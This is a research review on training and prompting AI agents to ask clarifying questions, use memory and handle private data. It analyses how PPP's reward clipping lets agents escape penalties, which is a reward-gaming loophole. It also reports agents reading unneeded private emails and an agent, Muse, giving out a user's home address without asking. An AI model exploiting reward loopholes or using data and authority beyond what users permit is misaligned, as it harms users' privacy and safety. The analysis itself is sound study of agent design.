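In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested several widely used coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks, which leave out information that only a person can supply. With default instructions, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. They then wrote detailed guidance on when and how to ask, reinforced it in the agents' standing instructions, and added a second tool for asking. Codex's score rose to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only to 15%.

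The new tool may account for some of Codex's gain. OpenAI had limited Codex's own question tool to Plan mode, and Trinh and colleagues found that the software around some agents discourages or prevents them from asking questions once they are writing code. The agents that already had a question tool used the new one much more effectively.

The wording also mattered. The original guidance let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. The researchers replaced this with a rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". Claude Code's success rate improved by 22%, which must be a relative gain of less than three percentage points, because its success rate never exceeded 15%. The rule alone did little for Codex. When the researchers also told the agents that they "MUST ask" and would otherwise fail, Codex went from 0.5 questions per try to 4.7 and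 reached a 53% success rate. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per try and reached 12%.

Forbidding an agent to take answers from the code does no harm in HiL-Bench, because the code never contains them. In an ordinary project, the same rule would make the agent ask the user which file sets the session timeout, which it could find in the code. The experiment therefore shows only that instructions can make an agent ask far more often. The researchers also found that the same wording can help one agent and make another worse.

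In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster use several agents to separate noticing missing information from writing code. This may help because an agent busy with a solution can notice a gap and carry on regardless, as Claude sometimes did in HiL-Bench. On a version of SWE-Bench Verified with information removed, their system solved 69.4% of tasks using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They report that it asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones. But success rates don't show how many of its questions the system could have answered by searching the repository.

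Later results cast some doubt on how well this separation works. According to *CONTRA* (2026), both plain prompting and Edwards and Schuster's system often miss necessary questions because they let the model decide whether to ask. CONTRA collects a wide range of possible questions, then filters for those whose answers would change what the code does. With a limit of five questions, it had the best combination of precision and recall for agents built on four different models. Its own developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing.

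Instructions can also make an agent state how unsure it is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that has the agent rate its confidence in its next action and, separately, how much the request leaves open. On the second scale, 0 means the request has exactly one correct solution, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If this rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask.

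Keeping the two ratings separate makes sense, because an agent that doesn't know which cupboard holds a mug may still know what the user wants. However, the second rating doesn't distinguish missing details that the agent could look up from those that only the user knows. The agent rates the request again at every step, so the rating should fall once the agent finds a detail, but it may already have asked the user by then.

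### How PPP trains an agent to ask

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a reinforcement learning method they call PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization. They call an agent productive if it completes the task, proactive if it asks useful questions that are easy to answer, and personalized if it asks them in the way the user prefers.

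The tasks originally had precise prompts. A language model rewrote each prompt to be vague, keeping at most one key detail. In the coding tasks, this cut the average prompt from 194 words to 11. The agent gets the vague version, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions using the precise one.

Each simulated user also has a preference about how or when the agent asks questions. One answers only multiple-choice questions, and another answers only at the start. A third wants the agent to try on its own first and ask only when it is really stuck, so for that user PPP directly rewards looking before asking. Sun and colleagues used 12 such preferences in training and kept eight others for testing, including that of a user who speaks only Italian.

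The simulated user then grades how much effort each question would take to answer:

- Low: the answer is in the precise prompt, so the user already has it in mind.
- Medium: the answer isn't in the precise prompt, and the user thinks about it but has to reply "I don't know".
- High: the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code.

In the coding tasks, a question is high-effort if answering it would require inspecting or debugging code. The agent could have answered most of these questions itself. In the web-search tasks, the grading separates questions about the user's preferences from questions about information the agent should find.

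The total reward for one attempt is:

total = task reward + question reward + preference reward

The question reward adds 0.05 if all the agent's questions are low-effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Suppose an agent asks what error message the user saw, which the precise prompt includes, and then which function produces it, which the user could find only by reading the code. The first question adds nothing, because the bonus requires every question to be low-effort, and the second subtracts 0.5.

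The preference reward adds another 0.05 if the agent does what the user prefers, and subtracts an amount that depends on the preference if it doesn't. If the user wants no questions, asking even one question subtracts a full point.

### What the question reward changed

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find which functions in a repository need changing. They tested it on 488 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified and repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. The three scores below run from 0 to 100. The task score measures how well the agent's list of functions matches the correct one. Proactivity is the share of sessions that took the user little effort, but a session doesn't count if the agent gave a wrong answer without asking. Personalization is the share of sessions with questions in which the agent followed the user's preference.

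| Model | Task score | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 |
| Trained with all rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 |
| Without the question reward | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 |
| Without the preference reward | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 |

Training for the task alone improved the task score as much as training with all the rewards, but left proactivity slightly lower than before training. With all the rewards, the proactivity score rose from 43.70 to 75.55. Without the question reward, it fell to 37.75, so the agent didn't learn to ask easy questions just because the answers helped it finish the task.

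The effect was much smaller on web-search tasks. Proactivity rose from 37.60 to 47.69 with the full reward and to 44.79 without the question reward. This gap of about three points is weak evidence because there were only 100 test tasks.

The trained agent also became better at telling when to ask. It went from asking questions in 50% of tasks with vague coding prompts to asking in all of them, and it still rarely asked when prompts were precise. Stronger wording produced a less clear separation in most of the Ambig-SWE models. But the vague and precise prompts differ so much in length that the agent could have learned to ask whenever a prompt was very short.

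The results depend somewhat on which model simulates the user. The trained agent scored 75.55 on proactivity when GPT-5-Nano played the user, as it had in training, and 89.45 when GPT-5 did. Part of any gain in this score could therefore come from how the particular model playing the user grades effort.

### How penalties can make an agent too quiet

Sun and colleagues also tested how reward size affects the number of questions agents ask. They report how many questions were good, but don't say how they defined "good".

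| Question reward | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also about 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus brought some of the good questions back. The share of questions that were good rose from 51% to 90%, but a developer who looked only at that figure could miss that the agent was asking far fewer questions. Some of the lost questions may have been unnecessary, since an agent can ask several good questions and together they can cover more than the task needs.

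### What clipping does to the reward

The agent makes eight attempts at each training task, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that score above the group's average. Before this comparison, the published formula raises any total reward below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. The table shows the effect of this clipping, leaving out the preference reward.

| Attempt | Total reward | After clipping |
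|---|---|---|
| Fails and asks nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fails and asks one high-effort question | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fails and asks only low-effort questions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Succeeds and asks nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds and asks only low-effort questions | 1.05 | 1 |
| Succeeds and asks one medium-effort question | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Succeeds and asks one high-effort question | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Succeeds and asks two high-effort questions | 0 | 0 |

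Penalties don't count on failed attempts, so an agent that fails loses nothing by also having asked the user to search the code ten times. A successful agent gains nothing from adding an easy question it didn't need, because bonuses don't count on perfect attempts. This second effect is probably useful. If the task reward gives partial credit, bonuses and penalties count in full until the total reaches 0 or 1.

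Clipping can make a high-effort question worthwhile on a hard task. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on its own and a 30% chance if it asks the user to search the code. Without clipping, the expected reward is 0.1 if it doesn't ask and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if it does. With clipping, the reward for asking is 0.5 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the expected reward rises to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, more than the 0.1 for not asking. In general, with clipping, a single high-effort question increases the expected reward whenever it more than doubles the chance of success. This gives the agent a reason to ask the user to search on the tasks where searching is hardest.

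The printed formula is also odd in that it clips the reward of the attempt itself but compares it with the average and spread of the unclipped rewards. Suppose all eight attempts fail, seven without asking and one after a high-effort question. The unclipped average is −0.0625 and every clipped reward is 0, so all eight attempts come out above average by the same amount. Training would slightly reinforce all of them, including the one with the high-effort question. This may be a mistake in the notation. If the code clips the rewards before averaging them, all eight attempts are equal and the model learns nothing from the group about which questions to avoid.

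### What real users thought

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience try three anonymous agents on 100 coding tasks, in 300 sessions. The trained agent scored 3.75 for overall satisfaction, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of cases.

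The trained model solved 71% of the problems, almost the same as the untrained model's 70% and well below GPT-5's 85%. Since it solved hardly any more problems than the untrained model, participants seem to have liked it for the way it worked with them. However, it asked more high-effort questions than the other agents. Some participants complained that its questions were too many, too general or repeated, and that it went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail.

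These participants could see the full problem description and the correct fix, so answering took them less work than it would take a real user who has to open the project. The study therefore probably understates how annoying such questions are.

### HiL-Bench's training experiment

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on tasks from HiL-Bench. They trained it separately on 120 coding tasks and 120 database tasks, and kept 30 more of each kind for testing.

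Ask-F1 gives one number at the end of a task, which makes it hard for the model to learn which of its questions helped. The researchers therefore scored each question as the agent asked it, giving +0.3 if it addressed one of the task's gaps and −0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated a question about a resolved gap. At the end, the agent also received a coverage reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about, so asking about two of four gaps added 0.5. The agent received no reward for completing the task.

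These numbers determine how sure the agent should be before it asks. Let *p* be the chance that a question is relevant. From the question rewards alone, asking pays if:

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.25

In a task with four gaps, each new gap also adds 0.25 to the coverage reward, so a relevant question is worth 0.55. Asking then pays if:

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.1 ÷ 0.65, about 15%

An agent that follows this reward should ask a question even if it expects five out of six such questions to be irrelevant. An agent that filled all four gaps with 14 questions would earn 4 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.2, slightly more than the 1.1 it would earn by filling two gaps with two questions. That ranking is reasonable in HiL-Bench because only the first agent can finish the task, but a person who had to answer 14 questions might disagree with it.

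The reward also encourages more questions than Ask-F1 does. If each relevant question resolves a different gap, Ask-F1 is twice the number of gaps resolved, divided by the number of questions plus the number of gaps. Another question raises the expected score only if its chance of being relevant is more than half the current Ask-F1. Suppose an agent has resolved two of four gaps with four questions, for an Ask-F1 of 50%. Its next question would need a 25% chance of being relevant to improve that score, but only 15% to earn a positive training reward.

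In both domains, training improved precision, recall and the share of test tasks solved. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than from training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognising uncertainty that it can't resolve alone.

A simpler explanation is that the agent learned what HiL-Bench tasks are like. Every task in both domains has several gaps that nothing in the environment can fill, and the same simulated human answers in the same way. An agent that learned to ask more questions, and more specific ones, would improve in both. Precision rose, so the agent didn't just ask more, but it might still ask when it had everything it needed. Each domain also has only 30 test tasks, so one task changes the success rate by more than three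 points, and small gains may be due to chance.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write questions for a separate coding agent. They rewarded it for asking about information that helps solve the task and that a user could probably supply. The coding agent solved 36.8% of shortened bug reports with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the trained model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

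One training method treats a question as answerable by the user if the answer appears in the original bug report. Its examples of questions that few users could answer include "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" An agent could often find that out by running the code, so a model that learns to avoid such questions leaves them to be answered by inspection. But this model asks all its questions before the work begins and can't look at the repository first. It can also earn a reward for asking which function to change if the original report named it, even though the coding agent might have found the function with a search.

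### Rewards for information gained

All of these rewards require a person or a model to sort questions into types. An information-gain reward instead measures how much a reply helps. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* applies this reward to look-ups as well as questions, but two similar methods reward only questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate model, the clarifier, to agents working on τ-bench. After each tool call, the clarifier sees the result and can ask the user a question before the agent continues. Its reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that the clarifier assigns to the user's true goal, and is zero if it doesn't ask. The researchers also made their simulated user strict, because a user who reveals the goal in response to a vague question would make vague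 questions look valuable.

In a test with a small clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, agents solved an average of 17.8% of tasks, compared with 15.4% without a clarifier. Training reduced how often the clarifier stepped in from 4.2 times per task to 1.3. Rewarding it instead for questions that another model considered good raised success on retail tasks from 16.5% to 18.3%, as much as the information-gain reward did. On airline tasks, which the clarifier hadn't seen in training, success fell from 14.3% to 8.0% with that reward but rose to 17.3% with the information-gain reward. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a three-point gain is one or two tasks, but the comparison still suggests that questions can sound good without helping much.

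The clarifier's reward depends on what the agent has already read. Asking the user for reservation details earns little if the agent has already looked up the reservation, but can earn a good reward if it hasn't, because the reply makes the goal more probable. The reward for a useful question is therefore highest when the agent has looked up the least. Training changes only the clarifier, not the agent that does the lookups.

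In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) propose CIGAsk, a method for questions about tables and passages. The model can think, ask or answer, but it has no tools, so CIGAsk cannot reward it for looking for information itself. Instead, CIGAsk rewards a question based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises that probability from 10% to 40%, the gain is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42. A fixed copy of the model scores the questions, because the reward could drift if the model being trained scored its own, as happens in Deng and colleagues' method.

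The reward for information can't tell a silent model that it should have asked, so CIGAsk adds a second one. If the request is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for staying silent. Suppose the chance that a request is ambiguous is *b*. From this second reward alone, asking pays if:

0.3b − 0.3(1 − b) > −0.3b, or b > 1/3

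If the model also earned a reward of 0.3 for not asking about clear requests, the threshold would be 1/2. Without that reward, the model is more likely to ask.

On a set of questions about financial tables, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to ask for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. The same base model with a prompt that allowed it to ask did worse than chance, asking on about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this data are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, the trained model asked about clear requests in about 22% of all cases and ambiguous ones in about 14%, so roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary.

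### What the rewards miss

The simulated users in these experiments have little information beyond a hidden prompt or a list of answers, so the reward can favor questions the agent could answer itself and penalize questions a real user could answer. In the payroll example from LHAW, the original prompt named the attendance file. PPP would grade "Which file has the attendance records?" as low-effort and could reward it, even though the agent could have listed the folder. A real user might have a firm opinion on whether to round overtime to the nearest quarter of an hour, but if the original prompt didn't mention rounding, the simulated user would say "I don't know" and the agent would lose 0.1 for asking. The effort scale identifies self-answerable questions only when the original prompt leaves out the facts that the agent could find.

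The gaps may also differ from those in real requests. Few people would cut a 194-word bug report to 11 words, and few tasks have four gaps that no file can fill. Real requests leave out what the user thinks is obvious, and much of that may be in the project or in earlier messages. An agent trained only on HiL-Bench could learn to treat every gap as a reason to ask, because asking was always right in its training.

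Neither PPP's reward nor HiL-Bench's penalises reading. An agent trained with PPP avoids a 0.5 penalty whenever it replaces a high-effort question with a search, no matter what it opens to find the answer. This did no harm in training, where the environments contained code and web pages. In an environment that also contained a user's private messages, the same reward would encourage the agent to read them rather than ask.

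### A proposal for a mixed training set

As an illustrative proposal, a developer could build three versions of an environment around one request, "Send the client the price we agreed." In the first, the price is in the project folder. If the agent asks for it, the simulated user replies, "I don't remember. Isn't it in the project folder?", so the agent still has to search. In the second, nobody wrote the price down and only the user knows it. In the third, the user knows the price, and it is also in a colleague's mailbox, which the agent's tools can open but which the user hasn't permitted it to read.

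The agent could earn 1 point for sending the right price and lose 0.02 for each search and 0.05 for each question. It would lose another 0.2 for asking about something that a permitted search would have found, and 1.5 for opening something off-limits. In the table, the agent always searches the project folder first.

| Where the price is | Search, then ask if necessary | Ask at once | Search, then open the mailbox |
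|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | 0.98 | 0.73 | Not needed |
| Known only to the user | 0.93 | 0.95 | −1.54 or lower |
| Colleague's mailbox | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.54 |

The 0.73 includes the search the agent still has to make after asking. The agent can't tell in advance which version it is in. If *q* is the chance that the price is in the folder, the average penalty is 0.02 + 0.05(1 − q) for searching first and 0.05 + 0.22q for asking at once. Searching first is better if *q* is more than about 7%. If the agent has good reason to think nobody recorded the price, it should ask.

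The developer shouldn't clip these rewards at zero. Otherwise an agent that opened the mailbox and found the price would score the same as one that honestly failed, so an agent that was likely to fail anyway would lose no reward by looking.

The developer could decide which answers count as findable by running the agent several times with a limited number of searches and nobody to ask, much as Pu and colleagues sorted their tasks. A weaker agent would need its own labels, since it will miss answers that a stronger one finds. The training mix should also include complete requests, so that asking nothing is sometimes right. It should include cases in which the user has given permission to read the mailbox too, because otherwise the agent might learn to avoid mailboxes instead of learning to check what the user has allowed.

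## Can past messages and saved memories replace a question?

A user who writes "Send the client the price we agreed" may have told the agent the price last week. If so, and if the agent is allowed to read past conversations, it can find the price there even if nobody put it in the project folder. Past conversations are also one of the few places where an agent can find a preference in the user's own words. But the user wrote those words about an earlier task and may want something different now.

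### Four kinds of record

| Record | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Current thread | The user's exact words, in order | The oldest messages, once the thread grows too long |
| Searchable past sessions | Exact words and dates | Anything the search doesn't find |
| Saved summaries | The main points, short enough to read every time | Wording, reasons and often the circumstances |
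| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | Rules that someone chose to write down | Exceptions, and changes that nobody added |

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these records in a test of whether personal assistants learn how each user likes to be helped. In one version, a language model condensed the oldest messages into a file called MEMORY.md whenever the assistant's prompt reached about 20,000 tokens, and the assistant always read the whole file. Three other versions searched saved messages or previously extracted memories for text similar to the user's latest message. In a sample of tests, the file gave the assistant a preference that applied to the situation in 60 of 111 cases, but the searches did so in only 7 of 334. In one case, a search of the raw messages returned a reminder the assistant had sent unprompted but missed the user's objection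 to it.

An agent with a search tool also has to decide to use it. The sample instructions in *M2A* (2026) tell an agent to search its memory when the user mentions past events or refers to something from long ago. The request "Book a hotel in Leeds" doesn't do either, so an agent following those instructions might never look for the user's favourite hotel.

Summaries are easier to keep up to date than a searchable store of past messages. In an example from *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), an agent that edited its own summary crossed out a user's old taste for spicy food and pork, while a similarity search could not rank the outdated messages lower. However, a summary can contain things the user never said. *DyadMem* (2026) has rules that bar an agent from saving its own speculation or anything a question merely implies, so if a user asks whether a shoe is broken, the agent mustn't record that it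 is.

People usually write AGENTS.md on purpose, so it is better evidence than a model-written summary. But a rule in it may apply to every task in the project, including some its writer never thought of.

### Does history save a coding assistant from asking?

A programmer who asks an assistant to "normalize" some data might want the values rescaled to a fixed range or converted to z-scores, which measure distance from the average. If this programmer always means z-scores, an assistant that has seen the earlier sessions doesn't need to ask. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 600 simulated coding sessions in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026).

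The researchers started with short programming tasks from HumanEval, a public set with automatic tests. Each simulated user had a personality, such as a senior architect or a panicking student, and two of six habits that make requests unclear. The habits included using private names for standard operations, leaving out conventions the user takes for granted, and assuming the assistant can see files it can't. A language model removed details from each task to match the user's habits, and the simulated user supplied those details during the conversation. Each user kept the same habits while the tasks changed from session to session. For each of 60 combinations of personality and habits, five completed sessions served as history and five new ones as the test.

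Xu and colleagues infer saved clarification from the share of sessions that the assistant solved in its first reply and the average number of replies it needed, with unsolved sessions counted as the maximum of eight. They don't count questions. A question and a failed attempt each use one reply, so an assistant that guesses wrong and is corrected scores the same as one that asks. The figures therefore show how often history reduced the need for another exchange, but not whether that exchange would have been a question or a correction.

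Each cell gives the result without history, then with it.

| Model | Solved in first reply | Solved within eight replies | Average replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.3% / 60.3% | 88.0% / 90.0% | 2.80 / 2.11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% / 46.7% | 85.3% / 89.7% | 3.22 / 2.46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.0% / 38.7% | 79.3% / 81.7% | 3.66 / 2.93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.3% / 32.3% | 77.0% / 82.0% | 3.71 / 3.08 |
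| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% / 31.0% | 74.3% / 84.3% | 4.42 / 2.97 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 17.7% / 29.7% | 77.7% / 82.7% | 3.93 / 3.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% / 23.0% | 23.3% / 27.7% | 6.44 / 6.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.7% / 21.3% | 56.0% / 74.3% | 5.34 / 3.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7% / 18.3% | 79.0% / 78.7% | 4.28 / 3.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% / 17.7% | 76.3% / 79.0% | 4.09 / 3.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7% / 16.0% | 10.0% / 30.0% | 7.45 / 6.25 |
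| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.3% / 14.0% | 76.0% / 83.7% | 3.97 / 3.38 |

History raised first-reply success by an average of 15.6 points and eventual success by 6.8 points, and reduced replies by about 0.8 per session. GPT-5.5 solved 89% of the HumanEval tasks on its first attempt when it had the full instructions, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

Some of the gain had nothing to do with knowing the user. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 five sessions from other users, it solved 29% of the tasks in its first reply, almost as many as the 31% it solved with the right user's history. GLM-5.2 solved 35% with other users' sessions and 47% with the right ones, so it did benefit from information about the individual. The comparison may understate the value of knowing the user, because there are only six habits. If Xu and colleagues chose the other users at random, about 60% of them would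 share at least one habit with the right user.

Two general-purpose memory systems mostly did worse than giving the model the old conversations. With one system, Mem0, GPT-5.5's first-reply success fell from 31% to 12%. It reached 44% when a second model first checked whether the history contained consistent evidence of what the user meant. If it did, the second model pointed GPT-5.5 to the most useful session. Otherwise, it listed what was still unclear. The check probably helps because it separates deciding whether the history shows what the user meant from deciding how to write the code.

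### Several people in one car

The users in Xu and colleagues' study never change their habits, and the driver's stored route preference in Kirmayr and colleagues' trip to Paris also stays fixed. *VehicleMemBench* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the task harder by giving each simulated car three regular occupants whose preferences differ and change.

The test has 50 such groups and 500 requests. Before each request, the assistant processes a history of about 80 events, most of them unrelated to the car's controls. It then has to put the car into exactly the right state. Chen and colleagues compared assistants given the correct memory with assistants that had to build their own, either as a running summary of up to 2,000 words or as a list of labelled entries, such as one for Gary's instrument panel colour at night.

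The 12 models succeeded on 55% to 91% of requests with the correct memory, 24% to 65% with their own summaries, and 9% to 19% with no memory. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model. Supermemory is a commercial system that keeps memories in several layers.

| What the assistant had to handle | Correct memory | Own summary | Labelled entries | Supermemory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
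| Occupants who want different settings | 93% | 68% | 65% | 64% |
| Indirect references, such as a nickname for a setting | 93% | 62% | 52% | 66% |
| A preference that holds only in some conditions | 87% | 63% | 52% | 59% |
| A preference that changed over time | 90% | 62% | 49% | 71% |
| An explicit correction of an earlier record | 89% | 69% | 67% | 74% |

Disagreements between occupants were comparatively easy to handle, perhaps because a name is easy to store with a preference. Conditions such as "only at night" were harder. With the labelled entries, the assistant handled explicit corrections much better than gradual changes, which makes sense because a user who says "that's wrong, I meant 22 degrees" tells it which entry to replace. Chen and colleagues ran each configuration once, and some categories have fewer than 100 requests, so small differences between the columns mean little.

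The assistants' memories also tended to keep the subject of a preference but lose the detail. An assistant might remember that a passenger likes the seat heated but not at which level. Asking would make sense here, but the test doesn't allow questions, so the results can't show whether an assistant would notice that its record was incomplete.

### Do agents notice that a preference is out of date?

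People seldom say when an old preference no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that still plans a bike commute has missed what it implies.

Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such cases and tested each in three ways. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55% of the tests overall. When the later remark concerned the same subject as the earlier one, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised that the old information was out of date in 92% of cases if asked directly. It accounted for the change in 71% of practical requests, but in only 30% when the request was worded as if the old situation still held, as in "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"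 Some of these failures are debatable, because a person with a broken leg might still want to maintain the bike. But "Book my usual hotel" is the same kind of request, and an agent could easily book the hotel it has on record without checking whether that is still the user's usual one.

Finding the newer message often isn't enough. LightMem, a memory system in the same test, retrieved it for 68% of the practical requests but gave a wrong answer in 79% of those cases. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that reviews old memories whenever new information arrives and marks those that no longer hold. The prototype raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 9% to 68%, though the model still passed fewer than half of the tests on practical requests.

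*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems when a user had replaced one preference with another. DeepSeek V4 Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it could read the full conversation, but in 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem. With the full conversation, telling it to use memory only when appropriate improved its results by 32% in cases where a memory conflicted with the evidence. The same instruction made it 13% to 21% worse at using preferences that were still valid. Asking it "Are you sure?" generally worsened its results, so having an agent reconsider its answer is a poor substitute for asking the user.

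All these tests use invented users. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) argues that synthetic histories miss much of what determines real users' satisfaction, including conflicting signals and feedback that arrives weeks later. The failure rates are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it happens with real users.

### When a past statement settles the question

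A past statement can replace a question if the same person made it explicitly and recently enough, about the same kind of task, and has not contradicted it since.

Whose preference was saved matters most where several people share a car, a repository or an account. The kind of task matters because people want different things in different settings. In Li, Chen and colleagues' test, a user in a personal conversation asked the assistant to take one task at a time. The assistant saved this as a general rule and then applied it at work, where the user wanted related tasks organised together. Across all the preferences that differed between work and home, assistants with the memory file got both settings right in 14% of cases, compared with 22% for assistants with no memory.

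How recent a message or saved memory needs to be depends on its subject. A preferred seat position may hold for years, and a project deadline for a week. None of these studies gives a cut-off, and the broken leg example shows that one event can matter more than many months.

Agents fill in missing details much less reliably when they have to infer a preference than when the user's history states it. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested agents on details that users left out, such as the class of a flight. With the paper's own memory method and no other context, GPT-5 scored 82 out of 100 when the same choice appeared several times in the history, and 76 when it appeared once. It scored 40 when it had to infer the choice from related ones, such as economy class from cheap restaurants and small hire cars. Yoon and colleagues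 point out that even an explicit choice may have been incidental if it appears only once.

To check for contradictions, the agent must look for later messages on the same subject, including those worded differently. If one of the five conditions fails, the record may still be good enough for a recommendation or a stated assumption.

### An example: the usual hotel

Suppose a user writes, "Book my usual hotel in Leeds for Wednesday." Last month they wrote, "Book the Station Hotel again. I always stay there when I'm in Leeds for work." If nothing has changed since and this is another work trip, the agent should book the Station Hotel and name it in the confirmation. If the user is taking the family this time, the agent should ask, because the earlier message was about work trips.

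Now suppose that last week the user also wrote, "Hardly slept on Tuesday. Trains under my window all night." The message doesn't name the hotel, so a search for "Station Hotel" would miss it, and the agent has to use the date to connect it to the booking. The complaint is also ambiguous, because the user may dislike the hotel or only that room. After complaining, they still called the hotel "usual" in their new request, which suggests that they would go back. But they may be using "usual" only to identify a place they are starting to doubt.

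What the agent should do depends on how easily the user can undo the booking. Suppose a question takes the user two minutes, cancelling and rebooking a refundable room takes five, and losing the money on a non-refundable room is as bad as losing 100. If *p* is the chance that the user no longer wants the hotel, booking costs less than asking when:

refundable room: 5p < 2, or p < 40%

non-refundable room: 100p < 2, or p < 2%

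If the complaint raises *p* from 1% to 20%, the agent should still book a refundable room and state its assumption: "I've booked the Station Hotel, with a room away from the tracks because of the noise last week. You can cancel free of charge until Tuesday." This works only if the user reads the message before the deadline. If the room is non-refundable, the agent should ask before booking, for example, "Would you like the Station Hotel again, in a quieter room, or somewhere else after last week's noise?"

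If the user had written "I'm never staying there again", the agent should ask even if the room is refundable, because the old record would show only which hotel to avoid, unless the user has changed their mind.

### For and against relying on memory

The main argument for relying on memory is that users dislike repeating themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that repeated questions and needless confirmations become a lasting burden even when the assistant completes every task. Someone who travels to Leeds every week and spends two minutes each time confirming the same hotel loses more than an hour and a half a year, and may see little point in having told the agent anything.

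One argument against relying on saved memories instead of asking is that an agent can mistake an exception for a rule. Suppose a user once stays at an expensive hotel because a conference is taking place there. If the agent saves this as a preference and books the same hotel for the next trip, the second stay will seem to confirm the preference. The agent can reduce this risk by saving the reason with the choice and by not counting its own unconfirmed guesses as evidence.

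Users also can't easily see why an agent acted on a memory, whereas they know what they said in answer to a question. If an agent books the wrong hotel because of a saved summary, the user sees only the booking and may correct that but not the record, so the agent repeats the mistake on the next trip. Li, Chen and colleagues found that assistants almost always selected the right preference when the researchers supplied it directly, and assistants would probably follow a wrong one just as reliably. If the agent mentions the message it relied on, such as "as in your message of 7 September", the user can tell it that the record is out of date.

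## What private information may an agent read to fill a gap?

An agent that searches old messages for the user's usual hotel may also read a letter from the user's doctor or a friend's account of a divorce. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional user, Emma, who asks her assistant to tell her manager that she is ill. The assistant searches her calendar, contacts and email. It finds the manager's contact details, along with fertility appointments and emails about IVF that it doesn't need for the task.

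This can harm Emma even if the message to her manager says only that she is ill. The emails stay in the agent's context and may also end up in the developer's logs. Agents often pass one tool's output to another, such as from a file reader to an email sender, and *AgentRaft* (2026) warns that private text can be passed on this way. A detail about Emma's treatment could later appear in a form or, if the agent saves it to memory, in an unrelated conversation.

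*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Toronto man, Matt Robb, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him online. Muse agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, and the buyer arrived late at night before Robb knew about the deal. The address was correct, but Robb would surely have preferred to be asked first. A user can withdraw an agent's access afterwards, but Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor quoted in the article, says there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

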